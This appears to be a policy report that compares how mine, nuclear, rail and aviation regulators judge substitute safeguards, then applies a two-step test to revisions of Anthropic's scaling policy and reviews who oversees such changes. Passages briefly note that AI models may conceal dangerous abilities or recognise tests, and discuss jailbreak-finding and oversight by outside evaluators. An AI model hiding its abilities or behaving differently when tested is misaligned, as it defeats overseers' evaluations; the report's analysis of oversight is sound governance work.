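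The Assistant Secretary chose a two-step test between these extremes. He first asked how well the substitute dealt with the original danger, a fire in the belt entry. The court called the required standard "roughly comparable success". He then counted every effect on safety, including those unrelated to belt fires, and required the mine to be at least as safe overall.

The first step stops an operator from abandoning protection against one danger to reduce another. The second stops it from solving the original problem in a way that creates a new one. Together they allow a substitute that is slightly worse against belt fires if better airflow compensates.

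The court found this reading reasonable. Congress had recognised that its expertise was limited and would go out of date, so it let MSHA grant exemptions. Under the union's approach, MSHA would have had to refuse any plan to ventilate the face with belt air, even one that demonstrably made the mine safer. The judges said Congress could not have wanted its standards to become "methodological fetishes".

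### Three gaps in the evidence

The Assistant Secretary had good evidence for much of his decision. Carbon monoxide detectors were generally reliable and, false alarms aside, worked better than heat sensors. He also had evidence that there was no other workable way to fix the mine's ventilation, and that belt air would add only a little dust at the face. But the court found three problems he hadn't resolved.

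The first was air speed, which can affect how well detectors work and how fast a fire spreads. MSHA had proposed a limit of 300 feet per minute, the highest speed at which its witnesses had studied the detectors. The Assistant Secretary removed the limit, apparently on his own initiative, and cited the same witnesses. He also relied on a research report and a letter that he had added to the record after the hearing, and he didn't let the union question their authors or present evidence in reply. The court told him to address these problems or restore the limit.

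The second problem was that friction on a belt can produce smoke without carbon monoxide, which the new detectors would miss. The Assistant Secretary replied that heat sensors would have missed it too. But the barrier would probably have kept some of that smoke away from the miners, and the new system included no substitute for it. He also argued that poor ventilation might carry smoke to the face even with the barrier in place. The court answered that the possibility of exposure hardly justified making exposure certain. It was more receptive to his point that belt equipment could make such smoke less likely. The remaining risk might be small enough for the other benefits to justify it, but he had never argued this.

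Finally, the union had evidence that the detectors often gave false alarms, which could lead miners to ignore them. The Assistant Secretary had considered how often the detectors missed real fires, but not how often they gave false alarms.

He could investigate all three problems without a common measure of barriers and detectors. He needed tests at higher air speeds, an estimate of how often belts give off smoke without carbon monoxide, and a count of false alarms. An AI developer that replaced limits on who can use a model with software that screens users' questions could look for similar problems.

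The court sent the decision back but left the exemption in force, because Emerald had already made the change and the judges had almost no information about the effects of temporarily reversing it. They also had no basis for concluding that the decision's flaws couldn't be fixed. They said they would reconsider if the Assistant Secretary didn't proceed with reasonable diligence. In the meantime, the mine could operate without the barrier, even though he still hadn't properly answered the union's evidence about smoke and false alarms. When regulators fail to justify a change, the people it affects may still bear the risk while the regulators look for better reasons.

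### After *Chevron*

The 1990 court relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so it did not decide that the two-step test was the best reading of the Mine Act. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in 2024.

This doesn't automatically undo the two-step test. The Supreme Court said it was not questioning earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*, and the D.C. Circuit has applied the test in later cases. But a court interpreting a new statute with similar wording wouldn't have to accept the regulator's interpretation, and might decide that "no less than the same measure of protection" rules out a substitute that protects only roughly as well against the original danger. A legislature that wants a two-step test for AI safeguards should therefore write both steps into the law.

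### Surveying instruments

The D.C. Circuit later adopted a stricter version of the first step, under which roughly comparable success was no longer enough. In *Rosebud Mining Company v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2016), the court quoted a 1991 decision that required a substitute to promote the original safety goals "with no less than the same degree of success". The second step still required overall safety to be at least equal.

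Several coal companies wanted to map their mines with battery-powered surveying instruments. MSHA's rules barred these instruments from areas where methane and coal dust were most likely to explode, because MSHA had not approved them as safe to use without causing an ignition. Mechanical instruments posed no such risk, but they were old and hard to buy. The companies argued that accurate maps also protect miners by keeping them from breaking into abandoned workings that may contain water or explosive gas.

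The Assistant Secretary allowed the electronic instruments on several conditions, and the companies challenged three of them as unnecessary. Mines had to stop producing coal while surveyors used the instruments in the dangerous areas. Surveyors couldn't use the instruments there when coal dust was visible in the air. Mines also had to switch to mechanical instruments if sufficiently accurate ones became available. The court upheld all three conditions.

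Much of the companies' evidence came from an expert who had tested whether dust and water could get inside such instruments. He hadn't tested the instruments the companies wanted to use, or taken them apart to check that they were similar to the ones he had tested. He also found moisture inside all the used equipment he tested. The companies also pointed out that surveyors had to switch off their instruments when methane reached 1 per cent, well below the 5 per cent needed for an explosion. The Assistant Secretary answered that methane detectors can fail or react too slowly.

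The case did include one numerical estimate, a one in ten thousand chance that a methane detector would fail just as an instrument ignited. An administrative judge had relied on it, but the Assistant Secretary rejected it because it rested on a premise that the engineer who gave the estimate disagreed with.

In the dispute over mechanical instruments, the court had no way to measure how much the greater accuracy of electronic instruments would help miners. The electronic instruments were accurate to about 1 foot in 81,500, compared with 1 foot in 10,000 for an acceptable mechanical one, but an expert had said that the lower accuracy raised no safety issues. The court did accept that, because mechanical instruments needed no special conditions, MSHA could spend its limited resources on enforcing other safety rules.

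The companies bore the burden of proof, which helped decide the case. Doubts about their tests counted against them, and so did their lack of data on how much miners' exposure to danger would fall if surveying were faster. The Assistant Secretary could impose conditions until he was satisfied that the original protection had been matched, without having to calculate how much risk the instruments added.

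### Nuclear emergency plans

Other industries have built similar comparisons into their procedures for approving changes.

| Method | Question | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear emergency plans (10 CFR 50.54(q)) | Would the change reduce the plant's ability to perform an emergency function? | An analysis that the plant keeps on file | The plant if the answer is no, and the regulator if it is yes |
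| US nuclear plants' voluntary commitments (NEI 99-04) | Would the change significantly affect safety? | The reasons for the original commitment and, if necessary, an assessment of hazards | Usually the plant, but it may need the regulator's approval if the answer is yes |
| European railways (Regulation 402/2013) | Is the new system at least as safe as a similar one already in use? | The existing system's safety record or analysis, and an assessment of any differences | The company proposing the change, after an independent assessment |
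| US aircraft design (14 CFR 21.21) | Do other features make up for a rule that the design doesn't meet? | Tests and analysis of those features | The regulator |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets a nuclear plant change its required emergency plan without approval only if the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness. Under the NRC's inspection manual, a reduction means losing some capability to perform an emergency planning function during a radiological emergency. The NRC's guidance lists these functions separately, beginning with assigning responsibilities and organising emergency staff.

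Suppose a nuclear plant's operator wants to replace its sirens with telephone alerts. The operator needs evidence on whether residents will receive warnings as quickly and reliably as before, but doesn't need a general measure of how protective sirens and telephones are. The NRC's *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2011) describes a method for evaluating such changes.

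If a change would reduce effectiveness, the NRC has to approve it first. According to an objector to an earlier change in this procedure, whose account is in the NRC's records, staff used to approve or refuse such requests by letter, with a safety evaluation attached. Plants now have to apply for a licence amendment.

On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed a package of 17 reforms, according to Power Magazine. The NRC says the proposal would make performance-based emergency planning available to all types of reactor. That would probably give plants more freedom in how they perform an emergency function, so they might have to compare unlike measures more often.

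### Nuclear plants' voluntary promises

Nuclear plants also make promises that go beyond the regulations, such as telling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in writing that they will inspect a pump more often than required. *Guidelines for Managing NRC Commitment Changes* (1999), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, explains how a plant can change or withdraw such a promise. Of the four methods, this one is the closest to revising an AI company's voluntary framework.

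The plant first checks whether a regulation already has a procedure for the change, as it does for emergency plans. If not, the plant looks at why it made the promise and whether the change could prevent equipment from performing its safety function, or prevent staff from making sure that it does. If either is possible, the plant has to answer three questions:

- Would the change significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident that engineers have already evaluated?
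- Could it create a new or different kind of accident?
- Would it significantly reduce a margin of safety?

If any answer is yes, the plant must abandon the change or discuss it with the NRC and obtain any approval it needs.

The plant then considers whether the NRC relied on the promise, for example by accepting it instead of issuing an order. If so, the plant can make a change that isn't significant to safety, but it has to tell the NRC. If it hasn't yet carried out the promise, it must tell the NRC as soon as practicable and before the promised completion date. If it has, it can report the change in a periodic summary. A plant can drop some promises without telling the NRC. For example, it can drop a measure meant to stop a fault from recurring if it no longer considers the measure necessary.

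This is looser than a non-regression requirement because it allows small losses of safety. The institute expects one or two sentences of justification to be enough in most cases, and it encourages plants to review the commitments that cost them most. But to answer the questions, a plant must consider new dangers as well as whether the substitute does what the original safeguard did.

The NRC (2000) found the guideline an acceptable way to manage commitments but did not make it compulsory. It had already audited eight facilities' commitment programmes in 1998. According to a letter from the Nuclear Energy Institute, those audits found no major shortcomings, but the NRC decided that more guidance was needed. NRC staff were later told to audit plants' programmes every three years. *NRC audit report for TMI of Commitment Changes*, published by the campaign group TMIA, concerns one of these audits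 at Three Mile Island.

The audits check whether plants' programmes are consistent with the guideline and whether plants carry out their commitments effectively. They are some evidence that a regulator can supervise changes to voluntary commitments without approving each one, but they don't show that each change left people equally safe. The guideline may also change. The NRC's *Fee Exemption Request for Review and Endorsement of NEI 99-04, Rev. 1* (2023) concerns a revised version.

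### A reference system and a parachute

A company proposing a significant change to a European railway can justify it by comparing the new system with a reference system that has already proved safe. Regulation 402/2013 also lets the company show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice or estimating the risk directly.

A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval. Its functions, interfaces and operating conditions must also be similar to those of the new system. If the two systems differ, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe, or add further safety measures.

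The EU railway agency's guidance includes an example about German electronic interlockings, which stop signals and points from sending trains onto conflicting routes. Engineers used an existing interlocking to derive the safety requirements for new ones. The comparison was manageable because the old and new systems did the same job, whereas comparing an interlocking with better brakes would have been much harder.

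Aviation regulators sometimes accept a much less similar substitute. Under 14 CFR 21.21, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify an aircraft that doesn't meet one of its design rules if other features provide an "equivalent level of safety". In 1998 it made such a finding for the Cirrus SR20, a small single-engine aeroplane. Manufacturers usually met the rule on spins by showing that a pilot could recover from one using the controls. Cirrus instead relied on a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground and a wing designed to make a spin less likely.

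A parachute and the ability to recover from a spin are very different safeguards, but both give people a chance to survive after the pilot loses control. Engineers could test the parachute and study past accidents to learn how spins happen, but they could not be as sure how pilots would behave. A pilot who tries to recover from a spin and deploys the parachute too late may get no benefit from it, so after approving a substitute, a regulator also needs to check how people use it.

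### Scoring AI safety frameworks

One could try to create a common measure by scoring different safeguards against the same checklist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0 per cent, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100 per cent.

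| Area | Median score | Highest company score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

Anthropic came first overall, just ahead of OpenAI, which scored 33 per cent. Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20 per cent or less. The last column gives the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its RSP, so it doesn't reflect the removal of the pause commitment in February 2026.

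Stelling and colleagues kept their method fixed to track changes over time, and two companies revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might give such teams unredacted versions of its publications, and its scores for outside verification fell. Google DeepMind had defined a threshold for automated research partly by giving an example, progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 of its framework refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates", and this loss of precision helped lower its score for defining thresholds.

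A reviewer could therefore use scores like these to spot a possible regression, but they would be a poor baseline for the level of protection because they measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how well the commitment works. A company can score well for defining a threshold even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before its release, and its score may not change if it then raises the threshold further.

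Like the AI Safety Index's grades, the overall score can hide a serious loss. The four areas count equally, so a company that lost 20 points on treating risks could keep the same total by gaining 20 on governance. For example, it might drop several safeguards while adding a risk committee and an internal auditor. A reviewer would learn more from the scores on individual criteria.

Small differences in score may not mean much. Stelling and colleagues had several people review the scores and published their reasons, but they acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree. Their results section lists governance scores of 38 per cent for G42, an Emirati company, and 35 per cent for OpenAI, while their discussion lists 42 and 39. The discussion's figures may be left over from an earlier round of scoring, but a requirement that treated any fall as a regression would need more precise scores.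 Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, also disclose that their organisation helped write G42's framework, which came third.

### What the comparisons depend on

The engineering comparisons work best when people have experience of both the danger and the safeguards. Railway operators can examine the record of a system already in use, and nuclear engineers can consider accidents they have already evaluated. AI developers have plenty of experience with attempts to get around their safeguards, so they can compare how well two filters block common kinds of misuse. They have much less experience of the catastrophes that their frameworks are meant to prevent. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a safeguard worked, because perhaps nobody capable of causing one tried.

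The danger also has to stay reasonably stable. Methane becomes explosive at about 5 per cent concentration, whichever instrument a surveyor measures it with. But an AI model's abilities can change with each new version, and attackers can adapt to its safeguards. Evidence from one model may not apply to the next, just as tests in air moving at 300 feet per minute didn't show how Emerald's detectors would perform in faster air. Stelling and colleagues also warn that AI systems might conceal dangerous abilities, which would make the tests less reliable.

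A reviewer needs to know what the original safeguard was supposed to achieve. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. Without such a definition, a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a substitute achieves the same result. Overall safety is also hard to judge if the comparison leaves out important dangers. Eight of the companies scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other four scored 10 per cent.

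AI developers can often run old and new filters side by side, as they can with tests, and compare them before switching off the old one. The Emerald mine couldn't do this, because it couldn't remove its barrier and keep it in place at the same time. Developers can't do it with a pause commitment either, because the commitment does nothing they could compare until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it.

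## A test for revising a safety framework, worked through

No court, regulator or company has a set procedure for deciding whether a revised AI safety framework protects people as well as the old one. The test below was constructed for this report, based on how courts and engineers have compared safeguards in mines, power plants and environmental law. It does not specify who would apply it.

A reviewer would take seven steps:

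1. Fix the baseline text, including promises that the company has adopted but doesn't have to keep yet.
2. State the hazard that each changed provision addressed, and the reasons the company gave when it adopted the provision.
3. Ask whether the replacement deals with that hazard about as well.
4. Compare the overall effects on safety, including new dangers and gains elsewhere.
5. Check whether the company has answered any earlier findings of its own that contradict its reasons for the change.
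6. Give credit only for what the company has to do under the new text.
7. Keep the old provision if nobody can make the comparison.

The test applies only to provisions that a revision may have weakened. Version 3.4 of the RSP made five changes. A reviewer could, for example, quickly approve the new duty to disclose redactions, but would have to examine the change that lets Anthropic leave the 30 days before publication out of a Risk Report.

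As in the Emerald mine case, a replacement has to pass two comparisons, one for the original hazard and one for overall effects. A company therefore can't abandon protection against theft for better protection against misuse. Only safety counts in either comparison, so the company also can't offset a loss of protection with the money it saves. "About as well" is a loose standard, but the evidence on AI safeguards rarely supports a more precise judgement.

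The rule about credit comes from *United Steel*, where MSHA lost partly because it had claimed a protection that its rule didn't contain. AI companies often describe safeguards in blog posts and plans, and they can drop those safeguards without revising their frameworks.

Keeping the old provision when the evidence is inconclusive resembles a default Anthropic once used for its models. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, if staff couldn't show that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. The default needn't be permanent, which makes it less harsh. A company can keep the old safeguard while it tests the new one, then propose the change again.

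### Excluding insiders in May 2025

The narrowing of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is the simpler of the two cases. The baseline is the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which had been in force for about six weeks when Anthropic narrowed the standard. The original standard counts as part of the baseline even though Anthropic hadn't yet implemented it.

Even so, people could disagree about what the old standard required. Some at Anthropic had thought it was meant to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model's weights, while others had thought it was less demanding. The company could argue that it had only clarified its intention. A reviewer who went by the text would probably reject that argument, because the old footnote explicitly excluded only one narrow group of insiders.

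| What the reviewer needs | What Anthropic published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The old and new wording | Both versions, with the changes marked | A clear statement of which insiders the old standard covered |
| The hazard and the original reasons | Its reasons for requiring ASL-3, and its security plans of October 2024 | How much of the risk of theft it attributed to insiders |
| The strength of the remaining controls | A list of planned controls | Which controls were working, and how they performed in tests |
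| The size of the remaining risk | A statement that relatively few employees might be capable of theft | The number of employees with access, and an estimate of how likely they were to misuse it |
| Any gain in safety elsewhere | No such gain in its explanation of the change | Whether security staff could now do something more useful |

The danger was that an employee would steal the weights or help someone else steal them. The thief could then run the model without the filters that block questions about weapons. Anthropic did not replace the protection it removed, so the comparison depends on whether the danger was already small enough to ignore.

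The small number of capable employees doesn't settle this. Suppose, with invented figures, that each employee with access has a 0.1 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 5 per cent with 50 such employees and about 18 per cent with 200. The reviewer would need to know the number of employees, the risk each one poses, and how far stronger controls would reduce that risk.

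Anthropic was more worried about jailbreaks than about theft. But a thief who publishes the weights gives a copy of the model without safeguards to anyone with enough computing power to run it. The company can often block a jailbreak once it discovers it, but it can't recall published weights. Theft could therefore matter as much as jailbreaks even if it is much rarer.

Anthropic also needed to address two of its earlier positions. In October 2024, it evidently thought insiders were worth guarding against, since it described plans to set up an insider threat programme, require employees to justify access to weights, make that access temporary, and simulate attacks by insiders.

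The other position concerns AI research, where Anthropic said the dangers generally don't depend on anyone stealing the weights. Yet the same version of the policy still required ASL-3 security, which is mainly meant to prevent theft, for any model that could do an entry-level researcher's work. If theft hardly matters for such a model, Anthropic needed to explain why it kept the requirement.

The October 2024 plans might also have helped Anthropic's case, but they don't count under the test because Anthropic called them non-binding. If the company carried them out and kept the controls in place, stealing a model may have been just as hard after the revision as before. Anthropic could have made the most important controls count by writing them into the policy when it narrowed the standard.

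The revision fails the test on the public evidence because Anthropic didn't show that the remaining risk was small. It might pass if a reviewer could see the company's access records and security tests.

Failing the test wouldn't necessarily have stopped the release of Claude Opus 4 eight days later. If Anthropic couldn't put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, the policy allowed interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company could probably have kept the stricter standard, admitted that it didn't yet meet it, and explained its interim measures.

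### Replacing the pause commitment

The baseline for the February 2026 revision is version 2.2 of the RSP. It includes the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, even though that promise had never led to a pause. It also includes the competitor clause and the allowance for interim measures, since they were part of the promise. GovAI notes that the old policy specified safeguards for two levels of ability beyond current models, while the new one covers only the next level.

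The pause commitment addressed the danger that Anthropic would build or release a model it could not yet contain. Risk Reports and the Roadmap might reduce the same danger in other ways. A Roadmap goal may lead staff to finish a safeguard before a dangerous model arrives, and a Risk Report may alert employees, directors or the public in time for someone to object.

But neither document requires Anthropic to hold a model back. Both help only if people act on them, like the alarms that replaced the Emerald mine's barrier. Under the new policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the RSP, usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed.

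A reviewer in February 2026 could only have predicted how well the reports would work, but some evidence has appeared since. In November, METR, which had access to extensive internal data, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. A promise to pause alone would not have given the public that assurance.

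However, the public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its RSP.

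Risk Reports may also come too late. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened, according to Zinner. The old promise had the same weakness, because Anthropic would have paused only after recognising that a model had crossed a threshold.

Much of this outside scrutiny doesn't count under the test. At that point, the RSP required METR's review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust had asked for it. Anthropic does have to publish regular Risk Reports, maintain a Roadmap and report whether it has met its goals. A reviewer could count the pressure of having to report a failure, but couldn't assume that Anthropic would achieve any particular goal.

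Anthropic explained this revision much more fully than the one in May 2025, but it didn't adequately address one earlier finding. In version 2.2, it said it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it said it couldn't commit to the stronger safeguards unilaterally. A reviewer would want to know what Anthropic had learned in the meantime about whether those safeguards were feasible, since their cost alone wouldn't justify dropping them.

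The comparison of overall effects depends on what rivals would have done during a pause, and the revised policy contains an argument about this but no estimate. The revision therefore probably fails the test if the baseline is the promise as written, because a duty to report a danger gives much weaker protection than a duty to stop until the company can contain it. The result may be different if Anthropic would never have stopped.

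### The promise as written or as kept

GovAI had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If that was right, people lost less protection in February 2026 than the wording suggests. A calculation using only invented figures shows how much the loss depends on the likelihood of a pause.

Suppose a company has a 0.1 probability of honouring its promise to pause, and a pause would avert 80 per cent of some harm. The promise would then avert an expected 8 per cent of the harm (0.1 × 80 per cent), and Risk Reports and a Roadmap would only have to avert as much to match it. If the probability is 0.5, they would have to avert 40 per cent.

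Now suppose that the reports and Roadmap would in fact avert 15 per cent.

| Probability that the company would pause | Expected protection from the promise | Would the replacement match it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | Yes |
| 0.1875 | 15% | Exactly |
| 0.5 | 40% | No |
| 1 | 80% | No |

The evidence about the real probability is mixed. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. That condition is much narrower than the old promise, which applied whenever the safeguards for a particular model weren't ready. But Anthropic did delay training by six weeks in November 2026. A short pause may have been quite likely and a pause of several years very unlikely, so a single probability could be misleading.

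If the reviewer discounts the old promise because the company might break it, they should discount the new one too. Suppose the reports and Roadmap would avert 15 per cent of the harm if the company took them seriously, and nothing otherwise. If there is an even chance that it will, they avert an expected 7.5 per cent, which is less than even the weakest promise in the table. GovAI notes that some people trust Anthropic's commitments less because of the revision itself.

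Discounting doubtful promises also rewards unreliability. If two companies make identical pause commitments, the one with a 0.9 chance of keeping its promise must replace 72 per cent protection, while the one with a 0.1 chance must replace only 8 per cent. The less reliable company therefore has more freedom to weaken its rules. A company planning to drop a promise would also have a reason to cast doubt on it first, for example by saying publicly that pausing alone makes no sense.

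Using the promise as written avoids this incentive, but it can keep an empty promise in place and block a useful replacement. If the true probability is 0.1, forbidding the exchange leaves people with 8 per cent protection instead of 15 per cent.

The company could avoid that loss by adopting the new measures and keeping the old promise as well. If it objects that the promise would be too burdensome to keep, it concedes that the promise has some effect on its behaviour. But that effect may be harmful, because the threat of a pause also gives the company an incentive not to declare its models dangerous.

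The calculation can include that incentive. Suppose a company would recognise a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time if nothing costly followed, but only 60 per cent of the time under a pause commitment. If it would then pause with probability 0.5, the commitment averts 0.6 × 0.5 × 80 per cent, or 24 per cent, of the harm. If the recognition rate had stayed at 90 per cent, the commitment would have averted 36 per cent.

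Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. That fits this argument, although companies have other reasons to disclose risks in a prospectus.

In the mine and air-conditioner cases, the courts used the published rule as the baseline even though the agencies no longer wanted to apply it. Unlike those agencies, an AI company often has no legal duty to keep a voluntary promise, but the reviewer can still use the promise's wording as the baseline. The fairest approach is to lower that baseline for exceptions the company wrote into the text, but not for the chance that it would break its word.

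Suppose the competitor clause would have released Anthropic from its promise in 60 per cent of cases. The written promise would then have been worth 0.4 × 80 per cent, or 32 per cent. This is far below 80 per cent but still more than twice the value of the replacement in the example. People who read the old policy could allow for the clause, although it was in a footnote, but they could not know how seriously the company took the rest of the policy.

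### When models become more capable

People can become less safe even if a safeguard stays the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people make 10,000 attempts to get a model's help with a weapon, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of them. If each of the remaining 100 attempts has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a usable weapon, the expected number of weapons is 0.1. If a more capable model with the same filter raises that chance to one in 50, the expected number is 2. To keep the danger at its old level, the filter would have to block 99.95 per cent of attempts, letting only 5 through.

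Keeping the same text therefore doesn't guarantee the same level of protection. Anthropic's promise not to weaken its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons covers only the safeguards, not the remaining risk. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for that risk but says it can't guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

Since the test applies only to revisions, a company could avoid it by leaving an outdated safeguard alone. A drafter could close this gap by requiring a new comparison whenever a company has to retest its models. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to test a model fully after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of algorithms) or six months' worth of other improvements.

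When a company revises a safeguard, the reviewer should compare the old and new versions using the models the company expects to have while the new text is in force. In May 2025, Anthropic argued that the abilities covered by ASL-3 didn't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. By July 2026, it was recommending much more for developers whose AI dramatically accelerates research. It said they should show that their models wouldn't significantly help even malicious employees with the highest level of access to cause a catastrophe, and that their controls should cover the chief executive too. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

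Excluding insiders may have been reasonable for the models of May 2025 but dangerous eighteen months later. A reviewer could therefore approve such a change only for models up to a stated level of ability. Beyond that level, the old provision would apply again unless the company made a new case for the change.

The pause commitment also becomes more important as the possible harm grows. Suppose an uncontained model would cause 100 units of harm. A pause that averts 80 per cent of it prevents 65 more units than a replacement that averts 15 per cent. If a later model would cause 1,000 units, the difference at the same percentages is 650.

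It is hard to predict which abilities models will gain while a revised framework is in force. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A company could therefore compare two safeguards carefully on its current model and still learn little about how they would perform on the next one.

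### Arguments instead of measurements

A sceptic could accept each step and still object that the test produces arguments rather than measurements. Two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the pause commitment because one put the probability of a pause at 0.1 and the other at 0.5. A company could also learn to write a plausible paragraph for every step, much as MSHA satisfied the court in 1997 with brief reasons. The calculations might even do harm by making guesses look precise.

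The test exposes missing comparisons, though it can't turn those guesses into measurements. In the insider case, it identifies facts that Anthropic has or could obtain, such as how many employees can reach the weights and how well its controls work in simulated attacks. In the pause case, the break-even calculation narrows a vague dispute about sincerity to whether the chance of a pause was above or below about 19 per cent, given the other invented figures.

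Companies can also measure some of what the test requires. Anthropic compared its automated system for finding jailbreaks with the bug bounties it had run against its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September 2026. If it later wanted to replace the bounties with the automated system, it could offer that comparison as evidence. A reviewer would also want results for chemical weapons, since the original goal covered both.

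Exposing a missing comparison is less useful if the company can keep the evidence secret, as Anthropic did with much of what METR saw. The results for both of Anthropic's revisions depend heavily on the rule that the old provision stays when nobody can make the comparison. Someone who would instead give the company the benefit of the doubt in that case could agree with the rest of the analysis and approve both changes.

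## Who could enforce the test on a voluntary commitment

When MSHA failed to justify its 2018 inspection rule, a court annulled it and the old rule took effect again. If an AI company weakens its own safety framework, a court normally can't annul the change. Several people and institutions have some influence over such a revision, but none appears to have a duty to compare the new framework with the old one.

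| Reviewer | What they review | Can they stop a weaker revision? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Proposed changes to the RSP | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same changes, as an adviser | Only by replacing directors |
| Annual outside reviewer | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No, but some can publish criticism |
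| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Compliance with the state's framework requirements | No |
| California's Attorney General | Breaches of SB 53, including breaches of a company's own framework | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Only if the change is deceptive or unfair |

### Directors and trustees

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can reject a weaker text for any reason, but the policy doesn't require directors to ask whether the new text protects people as well as the old one does.

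The trust has stronger powers over Risk Reports than over the policy itself. It approves some reports, has a say over outside reviews, and can declare that a public report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. But all these powers come from the RSP, so the board could remove them after only consulting the trust.

Anthropic's share structure gives the trust its strongest power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust elects and removes the directors who hold a majority of the board's authorised seats. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it could replace directors who approved a bad revision, and the new directors could restore the old text. Replacing directors would be a drastic response to a change like the May 2025 footnote.

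Ordinary shareholders have little say, because Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance investors' interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law lets shareholders with a large enough stake sue over that balance, but not members of the public worried about a weaker safety policy.

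The trustees could at least publish their objections. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, closes with a commentary from the trust. The trustees would need no new legal power to use that commentary to compare each year's revisions with the earlier texts.

### Outside reviewers

The yearly outside review of Anthropic's RSP covers only procedure. A reviewer could check that the board approved a revision and that the changelog recorded it, but a revision that met both requirements would pass even if it greatly reduced protection.

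An outside review of a Risk Report comes closer to the comparison that a non-regression requirement needs. In each report, Anthropic must describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last one and explain how they affect overall risk. The reviewers can publicly dispute that explanation. However, they compare practices, and a company can withdraw a promise about future models without changing any current practice. Their comments may also come too late, since Anthropic asks for them within 30 days of sending the report and doesn't have to wait for them before acting.

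GovAI criticised version 3.0 for requiring these reviews only under narrow conditions. One condition is that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic says it has met that threshold, but it could argue that no current model requires a review, because its announcement was based largely on future models. GovAI also suggested that Anthropic could help create suitable reviewers by committing to work with them.

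In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic, partly to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI promised a similar scheme, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both companies then sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

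Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff, though they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

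Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the weapons chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators who would see more and could publish without approval. The consultancy Accenture is another evaluator, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face.

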